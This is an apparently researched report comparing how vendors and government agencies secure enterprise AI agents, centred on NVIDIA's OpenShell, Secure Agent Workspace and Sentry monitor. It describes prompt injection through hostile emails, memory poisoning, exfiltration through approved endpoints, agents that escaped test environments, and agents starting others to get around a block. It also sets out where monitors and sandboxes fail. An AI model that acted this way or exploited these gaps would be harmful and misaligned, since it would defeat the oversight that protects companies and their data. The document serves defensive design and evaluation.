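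Companies can also block some unapproved use directly. On request, OpenAI will stop accounts with a company's email domain from connecting certain apps, such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub, to ChatGPT workspaces the company hasn't authorised. This would prevent an employee from linking a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT workspace. The block doesn't disconnect existing links, stop someone from copying text by hand, or affect other vendors' products.

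### Official standards still in draft

Companies do not yet have an official list of controls for agents. NIST is planning control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with guidance on using them. Of the five proposed overlays, one would cover single agents and another would cover groups of agents.

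NIST published the concept paper in August 2025. Digital Health Insights reported at the time that the first draft overlay was due in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system. As of its last update on 20 October, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the agent overlays only as proposals. That update renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

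NIST has made more progress on terminology. On 9 November, it released a draft report (NIST, 2026) that classifies attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce the harm, and includes a new index for attacks on agents.

| Document | Status | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays for agents | Proposed, with no public draft | Project page updated 20 October 2026 |
| NIST classification of attacks, SP 2400-102 | Initial public draft | Released 9 November 2026; comments close 18 December |
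| IETF framework for agent identity | Working-group draft | Adopted by 9 September 2026 |
| NIST example system for agent identity | No project description yet | Comments summarised by mid-November 2026 |
| Incident practices from NIST and partner agencies | Published as version 1.0, voluntary | October 2026 |

The incident practices are the only finished document in the table, and they aren't written mainly for companies that deploy agents. A company deploying an invoice agent can already use the general controls in SP 800-53, such as least privilege, but it has to decide for itself how to apply them to an agent whose tools may change next month.

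## What do vendors' reference architectures assume?

The official controls for agents are still in draft, so a company may well start from a vendor's reference architecture. A company that copies one also takes on its assumptions. To identify them, readers can ask what the design trusts, who or what the adversary is, where the design enforces limits, what a person must approve, and what is left to the customer. Vendors answer some of these questions openly and leave readers to infer the rest.

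NVIDIA has published three designs that fit together. OpenShell is software that confines an agent. Secure Agent Workspace describes a complete environment for running employees' agents. The Open Agent Safety Platform adds a monitor on separate hardware.

### NVIDIA's line between proposing and deciding

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* states the principle behind all three. Like Anthropic, NVIDIA distinguishes what influences an agent from what limits it, and gives final authority only to the environment the agent runs in.

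NVIDIA treats the harness as untrusted. Some developers now build harnesses whose core behaviour users can replace with plugins, and a harness designed to be modified can't reliably enforce rules against its own modification. Safety rules in a harness also tend to contain guesses about the model's behaviour, and these guesses go out of date when the model improves.

NVIDIA tells designers to assume that a model, harness, tool or memory "may be mistaken, compromised, or adversarial", and that its requests carry no authority of their own. These assumptions apply whether an invoice agent misreads a bill or follows instructions in a hostile email. They also apply to an agent started by another agent, which receives its own confined environment with limits it can't exceed.

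NVIDIA would let a reviewing model's risk score tighten an agent's limits but never loosen them, which is a narrower role than reviewing models have in some other products. The model could block a suspicious payment, but it could not permit a payment that the agent's policy doesn't allow, even if it rated the payment harmless.

The company accepts that this kind of enforcement is "not infallible", because a policy can be wrong. If the policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to any supplier, the environment will allow payment of a false $4,000 invoice.

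NVIDIA also describes four levels of protection, based on what an agent could damage. An agent that writes code with disposable data needs a restricted network, no production credentials and session recording. One that uses approved services needs short-lived credentials, masked data and spending limits. An agent that changes live business records, such as an invoice agent, needs access limited to its task, independent checks, and human approval for high-impact actions. The strictest level is for models running without their usual safeguards, as in security tests. It blocks communication by default and automatically quarantines the agent when necessary.

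### The four parts of OpenShell

OpenShell sits between an agent and the systems the agent uses. It can run existing agents, such as Claude Code or Codex, without changes to their code. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes four main parts of the system.

The **sandbox** isolates one agent. The operating system's kernel, its most privileged layer, limits which files and networks the agent can reach. These limits still apply when the agent runs code it has just written or starts another program.

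Each sandbox has a **supervisor** outside the agent's workload that checks every outgoing request against a policy. For some types of traffic, including MCP, it can distinguish reads from writes. An invoice agent could then look up a purchase order but not alter it, even though both requests go to the same service. The supervisor also holds the real credentials and inserts them only after a request passes its checks. Someone has to configure the supervisor to parse each service's traffic. Otherwise, it can presumably check where a request is going but not what the request would do.

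The **gateway** manages many sandboxes and their policies across a company. It lets teams share machines while keeping separate permissions. OpenShell's supervisor, not its gateway, checks individual calls the way a tool gateway would.

The **policy prover** uses formal logic to check a policy before anyone relies on it. An operator first defines a boundary, for example that an agent with access to customer records must never be able to send data outside the company. The prover either proves that the policy's permissions stay within the boundary or finds a specific action that would cross it. This could help security teams review the growing number of tool combinations, because they can examine a concrete violation instead of every permission.

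Such a proof covers only the permissions that the prover models. If a service has an undocumented function that sends email, the data could still leave even if the proof is correct. The operator might also set too loose a boundary, and the prover can't determine what the boundary should have been.

NVIDIA introduced OpenShell with another component, a privacy router, that chooses the AI model that receives the agent's text. The router can keep sensitive material on models run by the company deploying the agent and use outside models only where policy permits. The company, not the agent, sets that policy.

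An agent that runs into a limit can propose a change to its own policy, which a person must approve. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, so that users can approve or reject these requests there. This process lets an agent argue for more access. If a hostile email has misled the agent, its request may sound reasonable and still serve the attacker. The policy prover could give the approver some evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

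OpenShell is open source, and its developer guide includes the usual notice that the software comes "AS IS", without a warranty. NVIDIA also makes users solely responsible for checking the security of any outside material the software retrieves. A company that installs OpenShell therefore has to manage the risk of tampered components on its own.

### Secure Agent Workspace, Phase I

OpenShell protects one agent at a time. NVIDIA's *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design*, last updated on 1 June 2026, is a plan for running agents across a whole workforce. Each agent runs on a machine that the company manages, and the employee's laptop only displays the work, so the agent can keep running after the laptop is closed.

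According to NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory*, the design is meant to protect against accidental changes by the agent, such as deleting the wrong file. It also targets two kinds of attack: prompt injection and full takeover of the operating system on the agent's machine.

Phase I places its controls around that machine. The machine is a virtual machine (VM), a software-based computer with its own operating system, and each user gets a separate one. A program called the hypervisor keeps VMs on the same physical server apart.

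NVIDIA treats a separate VM per user as a precondition for all its other controls. NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* explains that agents write and run code even for tasks that look like simple data processing, such as summarising email. Containers would be cheaper, but NVIDIA considers them insufficient because code that escaped from one agent's container could reach others on the same server.

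NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* lists the main steps in Phase I:

- give each user a VM built from an approved image
- admit users only through the company's single sign-on
- block all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations
- require a person to approve any action that changes a business system
- send all activity logs to one place

These add to the protections a company should already have on its managed computers, such as security patches and intrusion detection software.

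A service called the access broker connects the parts. It checks each user's identity, opens a short session to the VM and records who connected. An agent that needs an internal system, such as the company's ticketing software, has to reach it through the same broker. Traffic to the internet passes through a firewall with a list of approved sites.

NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* assumes that the broker is the only route into the VM. If there is any other route, the design's guarantees no longer hold, which the document summarizes as "bypass = bypass-everything". The broker must also end a session within seconds when the company withdraws a user's access.

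The company has to provide this broker. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* lists it among the things the design takes from the customer's existing systems. A company with a weak broker could follow every other instruction and still have an insecure workspace.

Because the workspace can run for weeks, an attacker's changes could persist longer than they would in a short-lived sandbox. The company periodically replaces the VM's system image, which removes anything an attacker has hidden in the operating system. But the user's files and the agent's saved state are meant to last, so a poisoned memory could probably survive the replacement.

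### Phase II: signed policies and hidden credentials

Phase II also puts controls inside the VM. The agent now runs in OpenShell or an equivalent sandbox, under a policy that the company has digitally signed so that the software can detect any changes made since the company approved it.

NVIDIA's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation* shows how a policy gets from its author to the agent. Staff write and review the policy in Git, which records every change. The company then signs and publishes the approved version. A small program in each VM checks for new versions, verifies the signature and loads the rules into the sandbox. NVIDIA warns that changing a policy file doesn't affect what the sandbox enforces until the new rules are loaded.

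A credential proxy adds passwords and keys to permitted outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them, as Kasselman and colleagues also require.

NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* also describes a signed delegation record for each piece of work, which states the task, the resources and tools the agent may use, how long the permission lasts, and whether changes need human review. Logs can connect each action to a person, a workspace, an agent and a single tool call. The agent gets only a subset of its user's permissions. This rule would have kept the patching agent from deleting the firewall logs.

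NVIDIA intends the record to work with the Open Delegation and Identity Standard, a specification that would let products from different vendors exchange such permissions. The specification isn't stable yet, so a company that mixes vendors' products may have to connect them itself.

Of the two NVIDIA designs, OpenShell lets an agent propose a wider policy while it works, but Secure Agent Workspace doesn't let the agent or its user request a new network destination during a task. Only the staff who run the platform can add one. NVIDIA's *Agent Blueprint Patterns* calls for services, data and permissions to be "declared up front, not negotiated at runtime". The workspace can use OpenShell as its sandbox, so a company has to decide which rule applies. The stricter rule avoids hurried approvals, but it may leave an agent stuck overnight if a supplier moves its website.

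### What remains after a break-in

NVIDIA's threat model covers what happens if an attacker takes over the VM's operating system. NVIDIA calls that system "partially trusted", meaning it is hardened, patched and monitored but not assumed to be unbreakable. Which controls still work depends on how much the attacker has taken over.

| What the attacker controls | Controls left in Phase I | What Phase II adds |
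|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example through prompt injection | Approved destinations, human review of changes, logs | Sandbox, hidden credentials, a policy check on every call |
| An ordinary program in the VM | Process limits, approved destinations | Tighter process limits, credentials still hidden |
| The VM's whole operating system | Detection from outside, a kill switch, a clean system image, withdrawal of the user's login | Protection against altered policies, and hidden credentials if their proxy runs in a safe place |
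| The hypervisor | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The protection in the third row depends on hosting the credential proxy outside the VM. NVIDIA says the proxy "can be hosted" so that an attacker with full control of the VM doesn't obtain the secrets, but it describes this setup as part of a version for regulated industries. In a standard installation, a company should probably assume that such an attacker could get the credentials too.

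NVIDIA also says that Phase II adds a layer of enforcement that survives a compromise of the VM's operating system. That seems too strong for the sandbox, because OpenShell relies on the kernel to restrict files and processes, and an attacker who controls the kernel could presumably remove those restrictions. The most dependable controls after such a compromise are outside the VM, such as the firewall and the kill switch. A company that moves to Phase II therefore still needs everything from Phase I, as NVIDIA itself says.

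NVIDIA treats the hypervisor as out of scope because the cloud provider or the company's own virtualisation team has to protect it. The design therefore rests on the assumption that the hypervisor can be trusted, although NVIDIA doesn't put it that way. For customers who can't accept this assumption, NVIDIA suggests confidential computing, in which the processor protects a VM's data from the host machine.

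### Harms that the workspace leaves open

NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* uses Willison's lethal trifecta to divide the workspace into two versions. The public version can reach much of the internet but no private company data. The corporate version can use company data but has tight limits on outside communication.

NVIDIA says the corporate version removes one part of the trifecta, but "reduces" would be more accurate, because the agent can still communicate with approved sites and, after review, send messages. The design relies on the human reviewer to catch data leaving in those messages.

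Like Willison, NVIDIA acknowledges that breaking the trifecta addresses only data theft. It lists destructive changes, overloaded internal systems and false model output among the remaining harms. NVIDIA also says the workspace doesn't replace security review, code review or careful change management. The workspace isn't meant for software that serves other users, so a company building a customer-service agent for the public would need a different design.

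### What a person must approve

The workspace relies heavily on human approval. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* gives a starting point for each type of service:

| Service | What the agent may do alone | What needs review |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Search, read, draft a change | Merging the change |
| Tickets, wikis and databases | Search, read, draft an update | Changing, assigning or closing a record |
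| Email and chat | Search, read, summarise, draft a message | Sending it |

An operations agent may likewise draft a fix for a failing system, but a person has to review the fix before the agent applies it.

NVIDIA gives three reasons for strict human review of changes. Review is the last line of defence after the network limits and hidden credentials, and an approved change is often hard to reverse. Review also makes a named person accountable, and regulated industries such as finance and healthcare often require it.

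The rules let an agent read and summarise without review when its inputs are trustworthy and a person will read the result. But work that involves untrusted data, or whose output goes to another agent, "must always trigger human review". Read literally, this would require review for every supplier invoice an agent reads and every outside email an assistant summarises. Yet the baseline for email allows summaries without mentioning review. A company has to decide which to follow, and the stricter reading would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

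NVIDIA expects agents to keep working while their users are offline, with proposed changes waiting for approval. An employee could therefore arrive in the morning to a long queue. The design implicitly assumes that people will read each item carefully.

### Sentry and the Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA (2026) published the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September, after several AI developers reported that agents had escaped from test environments and reached systems they were not supposed to access. NVIDIA compares the problem to the early web, which became safer when browsers isolated each page instead of relying on web developers to behave well.

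The platform runs OpenShell on NVIDIA's Vera processors and a monitor called Sentry on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a separate chip that can handle a server's network traffic and security. According to Mascellino, NVIDIA says that Sentry watches agents continuously and can quarantine or stop one within milliseconds. NVIDIA (2026) adds that Sentry governs agents' requests for access.

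The separate chip addresses a weakness in Phase II. An attacker who controls a server's operating system may be able to switch off a monitor that runs on it, but would need another way into the DPU. In the June workspace design, BlueField chips were only an optional way to speed up controls and separate them from the server, but by September NVIDIA had made them the basis of a product.

According to a summary on NVIDIA's page, generated by one of the company's own models, the DPU in its Vera Rubin POD systems sits on the only path between a server and the AI model. If so, Sentry could stop an agent by cutting it off from its model.

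NVIDIA states that Sentry works in an isolated trust domain. A customer therefore has to trust the DPU, the software on it and the people who set its policies. Sentry also can react only to problems it detects. It might stop an agent that suddenly contacts hundreds of unknown servers, but a single false payment to an approved supplier would look much like a real one.

### What a company can get now

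| Part | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | A supported computer; NVIDIA says it can also extend to Arm and Intel platforms | Broadly available as open source since 28 September 2026 |
| Secure Agent Workspace, Phase I | VMs, single sign-on, an access broker and a firewall | NVIDIA says customers can deploy it today |
| Secure Agent Workspace, Phase II | Phase I, plus a sandbox, a policy-signing service and a credential proxy | Published design; the sandbox is available, but the company must connect the other parts |
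| Sentry | BlueField-4 hardware | Optional part of the platform announced on 28 September 2026 |

Phase I consists mostly of ordinary enterprise technology. NVIDIA has published instructions for building it on a company's own servers with Red Hat's OpenShift, or in Microsoft's Azure cloud. To start quickly, a company could set up Phase I with products it may already own and add OpenShell later.

More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and SAP, are working with the Open Agent Safety Platform. Interest is wide, but "working with" could mean anything from a pilot project to daily use.

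### Who is responsible for what

NVIDIA's workspace requires the customer to supply single sign-on, the keys that sign policies, a store for secrets and a system that collects and analyses logs. Before turning on any autonomous agent, the customer must also publish rules on how sensitive each type of data is. NVIDIA can't write those rules because it doesn't know which of a customer's documents are confidential.

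How much the customer has to do depends largely on who runs the agent. OpenAI distinguishes two arrangements:

| | Enterprise-managed agent | Platform-managed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent | The customer, on infrastructure it controls | The provider |
| What the provider secures | The model service and the data sent to it | The service, the infrastructure and the separation between customers |
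| Credentials | The customer manages them | The provider protects any that it stores; the customer limits what they allow |
| Who may use the agent, and for what | The customer decides | The customer decides |

The last row is the same in both columns because a provider can keep customers' data separate but can't know whether a particular clerk should be able to pay invoices.

Many products mix the two arrangements. An agent may run on the provider's servers and use a connector inside the customer's network. OpenAI says the customer remains responsible for such a connector. If an attacker used the provider's agent to reach a database through a badly configured connector, each side would have secured only part of the path.

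A customer also sees less of a platform-managed agent. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the infrastructure may be opaque and advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply. They should do this before an incident, because the provider may not keep a record of tool calls that the company would need.

OpenAI assumes almost as broad an adversary as NVIDIA does. It tells companies to treat all retrieved content as untrusted and to ensure that controls hold even when an agent is "mistaken or misaligned". But OpenAI gives the harness a larger role. It suggests placing "guardian agents" there to quickly evaluate and authorise access requests, as a helpful addition to conventional security. NVIDIA would not let anything in the harness grant authority. In practice, the two approaches differ less than this suggests, because OpenAI also wants the affected system to enforce its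 own limits.

Anthropic leaves more of the design to the customer. Its deployment guide compares several ways to isolate an agent and says the right combination depends on the customer's threat model. This freedom is useful to experienced teams, but a company without a threat model would not know which combination to choose.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

The three largest cloud providers also describe how they secure agents. The main documents below date from 2025, so customers should compare them with the current terms of each service.

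Microsoft's Security Response Center published its approach to indirect prompt injection in July 2025. Microsoft uses classifiers and marks outside text to make attacks less likely to succeed. It also plans for some to succeed, so it blocks known ways of leaking data, limits what its assistants can access and asks for user consent before certain actions. The adversary in that document is mainly an outsider who plants text. Microsoft handles agents' identities separately through Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent its own directory entry.

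Microsoft divides responsibility for AI into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft handles most of the first two, and the customer handles data access, user accounts and staff training. A customer that builds its own agent on Azure takes on much of the application layer as well. Under NVIDIA's instructions for Azure, for example, the customer has to set up the firewall, the secret store and the VM's identity. NVIDIA and Microsoft are also working to bring OpenShell to personal agents on Windows (NVIDIA, 2026).

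Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs agents through a service called Bedrock AgentCore, which gives each user session its own small virtual machine and deletes the machine when the session ends. An intruder therefore has less time to hide there than in NVIDIA's long-lived workspace. In December 2025, AWS announced a policy feature that checks tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code, but it can check only the calls that pass through that gateway.

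AWS's Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix, published in November 2025, varies human approval across four levels of agent autonomy. At the first level, an agent can't change anything. At the second, a person approves every change. At the third, a person starts the task and the agent then acts alone. At the fourth, agents start work by themselves. The customer chooses the level and should add stronger controls as autonomy increases. Under AWS's general shared responsibility model, AWS secures the cloud and customers secure what they put in it, which for an agent would include its code, permissions and policies.

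Google's *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) identifies unintended harmful actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as the main dangers. Google wants agents to have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. It combines fixed rules outside the model with defences that use AI models, because it considers neither sufficient alone. A policy engine can allow an action, block it or require the user to confirm it. Google wants confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, such as large financial transactions.

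That paper focuses more on how Google thinks agents should work than on what a customer must do. For its cloud services in general, Google uses the term "shared fate" to mean that it should help customers with secure default settings and tested designs instead of only listing their duties. The customer still decides who gets access and which data an agent may use.

In the table, "inferred" marks an answer that follows from a vendor's design but that the vendor doesn't state.

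| Vendor | What it trusts | Adversary | Where it enforces limits | What a person must approve | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | The access broker; the hypervisor (inferred); the VM's operating system in part | Any model, harness, tool or memory that is mistaken, compromised or hostile | The network edge, the VM, the sandbox and the credential proxy; optionally a separate chip | Changes to business records, outgoing messages, and work with untrusted data | Login, broker, signing keys, secret store, log analysis and data rules |
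| OpenAI | The systems that enforce limits (inferred); the provider, if it runs the agent (inferred) | Untrusted content, compromised tools, and mistaken or misaligned agents | The affected system, the runtime and the network, with help from the harness | Production changes, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions | Access, delegated authority and approvals; also the runtime and credentials if the customer runs the agent |
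| Microsoft | Its own platform and access controls (inferred) | Mainly outsiders who plant text | Data permissions and blocks on known leaks, alongside classifiers | Certain actions, depending on the product | Data access, accounts and training; more for agents the customer builds |
| AWS | Its cloud infrastructure and session isolation (inferred) | Agents that exceed their limits, and outside attackers (inferred) | A virtual machine for each session, and a gateway for tool calls | Depends on the level of autonomy the customer chooses | Agent code, permissions, policies and the level of autonomy |
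| Google | The policy engine (inferred) | Hostile content and agents that misread their task | Fixed rules outside the model, alongside AI-based defences | Critical or irreversible actions | Access and choice of data |

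## Where do those assumptions match outside assessments, and where do they differ?

Vendors, government agencies and outside reviewers agree on much of the basic design. They want limits enforced outside the model, access denied unless a policy allows it, credentials kept away from the agent, and logs of its actions. They differ more on how much risk remains once a company has these protections.

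### Where they agree

NVIDIA (2026) wrote in October that "an agent cannot govern itself", so OpenShell treats an agent's workload as untrusted for as long as it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also ask for constraints that agents can't override. In *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, Ashley (2026) agrees from a buyer's perspective. Ashley argues that guardrails inside the agent's own process are weak because the agent can reason around them, and hostile text or a tampered component can disable them. Ashley thinks companies should demand outside enforcement from every product that runs agents. Ashley's employer, the research firm Futurum, has worked for companies that the article discusses.

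The agencies and NVIDIA agree less closely on credentials. The agencies want keys that expire when the job ends, while NVIDIA also keeps the real key where the agent can't read it. NVIDIA's design is stricter because an attacker who steals a short-lived key from an agent can still use it until it expires.

Logging was a weak point in March, when Ashley found that OpenShell had interfaces for monitoring data but that NVIDIA gave them little prominence. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, a version released on 3 November lets sandboxed agents send step-by-step records to a company's own collection system.

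### The article on Trend Micro's site

Trend Micro published one of the more detailed criticisms of OpenShell in March 2026, soon after NVIDIA announced it. Fernando Tucci first published the article on his personal blog. The article assesses NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which packages OpenShell with the open-source agent OpenClaw and NVIDIA's own models. Tucci draws on announcements, documentation and other people's research, and reports no tests of the software.

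Much of the article is praise, especially for OpenShell's use of the kernel to isolate agents. The policies are in a readable text format, so an auditor can review an agent's permissions without reading code. Tucci most values that permissions are checked in a layer the model can't influence, and calls this "the right design".

The main criticism is that OpenShell doesn't evaluate the meaning of the requests it allows. According to the article, if a company's policy lets an agent send traffic to the billing department's MCP server, OpenShell forwards the agent's requests without checking what the agent is asking for or whether its instructions came from a tool description that an attacker had altered. Tucci compares expecting these checks from OpenShell to expecting a network firewall to prevent SQL injection, and so regards their absence as a limit of scope, not a design flaw. But the article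 adds that nothing else in NemoClaw performs them.

Tucci also notes that NemoClaw has no defence against poisoned memory and offers no cryptographic proof that the model running in the sandbox is the one the company approved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar check, in which agents prove they are running expected, unmodified code. If an outside provider hosts the model, though, that provider would have to supply the proof.

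The article cites a BlueRock Security scan of more than 9,000 MCP servers. In 36.7% of them, an attacker might get the server to send requests for them, and in 43% an outsider's text might run as a command. Like other scans, this one doesn't show how many of the servers a given company uses are flawed. The article also cites a study of 847 attack scenarios, in which connecting agents through MCP raised attack success rates by 23% to 41%. The article doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, which makes a large difference if the original rate was low.

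Tucci recommends using OpenShell to limit the damage from a compromised agent, mapping which agents call which others, and treating every MCP server as hostile. The article also recommends buying or building a layer that inspects what each tool call would do before it runs, and mentions a growing market for such tools.

Under its TrendAI name, Trend Micro sells software that scans MCP connections, inspects prompts and responses, and blocks restricted tools when an agent tries to use them. The software works with OpenShell, so the company gains if customers adopt OpenShell but decide it isn't enough on its own. That is a reason to check the criticism against NVIDIA's own documentation, which supports much of it.

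### What NVIDIA's MCP rules answer

An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* has detailed rules for three kinds of traffic, but not for MCP. For ordinary web requests, a "read-only" policy allows the methods that normally just fetch information. MCP usually sends lookups and changes to the same address by the same method, so such a policy probably couldn't allow lookups while blocking changes.

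In later documentation, NVIDIA describes rules for MCP traffic that can allow reads and block writes, if the company deploying the agent has configured them. With such rules, an invoice agent could look up a bill on the billing server but not issue a refund. These rules answer the complaint that OpenShell lets through every request to an approved server.

The complaint about meaning still applies. If the agent's job includes creating payments, the policy has to allow them, even when a forged email prompted the payment. Reads can also leak data when writes are blocked, since a search request sent to another firm's server can carry confidential text. The company also needs an accurate list of which tools make changes, and it can't safely rely on an untrusted server's own descriptions for this.

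NVIDIA may be moving towards some checks on whether an agent's actions make sense. On 1 December, it published an article on reducing delays from "decision models" used in agent security. Such a model might detect a refund that makes no sense, but it could also miss one. Under the rule NVIDIA set out in August, the model's output could only tighten an agent's limits.

### Is an approved destination safe?

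NVIDIA's own statements conflict on this question. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to ensure no AI agent data leaves* (2026), a marketing page from March, says OpenShell "ensures no AI agent data leaves your corporate network" by blocking unlisted destinations and sending the agent's model requests to servers inside the company. An NVIDIA blog post republished by WWT, a technology services company, says an agent can't leak credentials or private data "even if compromised".

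NVIDIA is much more careful in its technical documentation. It warns in its description of the network policy that "Each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path". The company's August article on the agent stack also lists an allowed service moving data in unintended ways as a common security gap.

This is close to what the critics say. Trend Micro's article describes a theft that OpenShell would record as approved traffic because the destination was on the approved list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a compromised agent could use its tools to take data out unnoticed. In one case, Claude Cowork did upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service.

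The marketing claim could be true for an agent that has no approved route to the outside, but not for an invoice agent that answers suppliers. Limiting an agent to internal destinations isn't enough either if one of them is the company's mail server. The claim about credentials has better support, because OpenShell can let an agent use a service without seeing the password, though it can't hide a contract that the agent has to read.

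### Can one agent trust another?

NVIDIA assumes any agent may be compromised and relies on limiting each one separately. It also acknowledges that agents delegate work, share memory and call one another, so one mistake can spread quickly.

Limits on individual agents don't prevent every harmful exchange between them. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and another makes payments. A hostile email deceives the first agent, which asks the second to pay a false invoice. Neither agent exceeds its limits, because the first may send messages and the second may make payments. Tucci describes OpenShell as "completely blind" to what happens between agents. That description was probably too strong once NVIDIA had added the MCP rules, but those rules wouldn't stop this payment.

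The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend authenticating every message between agents, checking that it is recent and unaltered, and keeping a unified log of the exchanges. These measures would stop an attacker from forging an approval or resending an old one. They wouldn't stop the false invoice, because the first agent really does send the message. For such cases, the agencies suggest filters that analyse meaning and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, but both can make mistakes. A purchase-order check in the payment system is again more reliable.

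NVIDIA has also described a defence against groups of agents that evade a limit together. *Nvidia releases AI safety software* (Nellis, 2026) quotes Ali Golshan, a senior director at NVIDIA, as saying that the company's tools use mathematical formulas to detect workarounds, such as an agent starting several others to get around a block on itself. This differs from the case of a payment agent deceived by a false request, because that agent isn't trying to evade a limit.

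### Does the design cover poisoned memory?

The article on Trend Micro's site says NemoClaw offers "zero defense for memory poisoning" and that the original message may be gone from the logs by the time the poisoned memory does harm. Pirch and colleagues found that an add-on could write directly into NemoClaw's memory.

NVIDIA treats an agent's memory as untrusted and doesn't let it grant permissions, so a false note about a supplier's bank account can't give an invoice agent access to a new system. But the agent may still use its existing access to pay the wrong account.

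The phrase "zero defense" leaves out these limits and OpenShell's file policy, which would presumably let a company make an agent's memory files read-only. That would block the most direct route to poisoning, but it would also stop the agent from saving anything useful. NVIDIA encourages companies to use memory more. In September, it published a guide to building a "memory-driven" agent, reasoning that an agent without stored context has to reconstruct it.

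The official guidance is limited here too. The agencies advise companies to monitor what agents do with their memory, which helps detect poisoning after it happens. They also say that agents should consider how far to trust each source, which leaves the decision to the model.

### Who makes sure the policy is right?

NVIDIA concedes that enforcement outside the model is only as good as the policy it enforces. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may gain unintended access when a list of permitted resources is incomplete or out of date.

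A policy can also look stricter than it is. The earlier version of the NVIDIA reference describes several settings with this effect:

- In "audit" mode, OpenShell records a forbidden request but lets it through.
- If the policy names a destination without naming the type of traffic, OpenShell passes the traffic along without applying rules to its content.
- If the operating system lacks the feature that protects files, the default setting issues a warning and starts the agent anyway. A stricter setting refuses to start.

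Audit mode is useful because it lets a company test a rule without interrupting work, and the lenient default is useful because it allows for folders that exist only on some machines. But a security team could approve a well-written policy and never learn that part of it had no effect. Proving that the permissions are safe with NVIDIA's policy prover doesn't help if the sandbox isn't enforcing them.

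NVIDIA has partly addressed this. Phase II of its workspace design calls for automatically checking, before every action, that the security rules are active and working. Agent Security Index reports that since 27 October, OpenShell's gateway has started only if the company has set up user authentication. Customers can still loosen the protections. In its NemoClaw guidance, NVIDIA says they can tune every control and that "each change shifts the risk profile".

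Fixing a mistake in the rules may also interrupt the agent. In the earlier reference, network rules could change while the agent was running, but changing the file rules required destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. This matters more for an agent meant to run for weeks than for one that runs for ten minutes.

### Does human approval work at scale?

The agencies reserve human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. In June, NVIDIA told companies to require approval for any action that changes a system, but in August it asked for approval only for high-impact actions by agents that work on live systems. Under *Network Policies*, part of NVIDIA's NemoClaw documentation, an operator also has to approve or deny each attempt to reach an unlisted destination as it happens.

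According to Blockchain News, NVIDIA warns in its guidance on coding agents that developers who have to approve every action start approving without reading. NVIDIA instead proposes tiers, in which a company bans some actions outright, lets the agent work freely in its own workspace, lists the outside services the agent may use, and has a person decide the remaining cases. This approach is closer to the agencies' position than the June design is.

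In a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, each employee's agent proposes 20 changes a day, for a total of 100,000. Reviewing 20 proposals at 30 seconds each would take an employee a manageable ten minutes a day. If one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, the agents would make ten harmful proposals a day. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. At that rate, employees would approve eight or nine of the ten.

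Now suppose only one change in 20 counts as high-impact. Each employee then gets one request a day and can read it properly. The other 95,000 changes go ahead unreviewed, so the company depends on having classified them correctly and on the limits in the affected systems. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them, which the agencies give as a further reason not to rely on people to watch everything.

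### Low-risk tasks or the whole workforce?

The widest gap is over how much companies should use agents. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also said never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In an article on 29 June, NVIDIA presented its workspace as a way to give "autonomous, always-on AI agents" to a company's "entire employee base". It noted that agents can have access to sensitive company data and said the workspace can make this access acceptable.

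These positions would be compatible if every employee's agent did only low-risk work, but they conflict on particular tasks. The table's right-hand column is an interpretation, since the agencies don't rule on these examples.

| Task | NVIDIA's position | Probable result of the agencies' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise public web pages | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summarise an employee's email | Allowed without review in the basic rules | Ruled out if the mailbox holds sensitive messages, as most do |
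| Draft a code change | Allowed, with review before merging | Allowed if the code isn't sensitive |
| Pay an invoice | Allowed with narrow access, independent checks and approval where the impact is high | Ruled out |

The email example is the most revealing because summarising email is among the most ordinary uses of an assistant. NVIDIA's rules focus on whether an agent changes anything, while the agencies' advice also depends on what the agent reads.

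The agencies' document isn't entirely consistent. It says to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks, but elsewhere recommends starting with them and increasing an agent's access in stages. It also describes how several agents and a person should jointly approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents only did low-risk tasks. Probably the restriction describes what the agencies think is prudent now, and the rest is meant for organisations that will go further and for a time when standards have matured.

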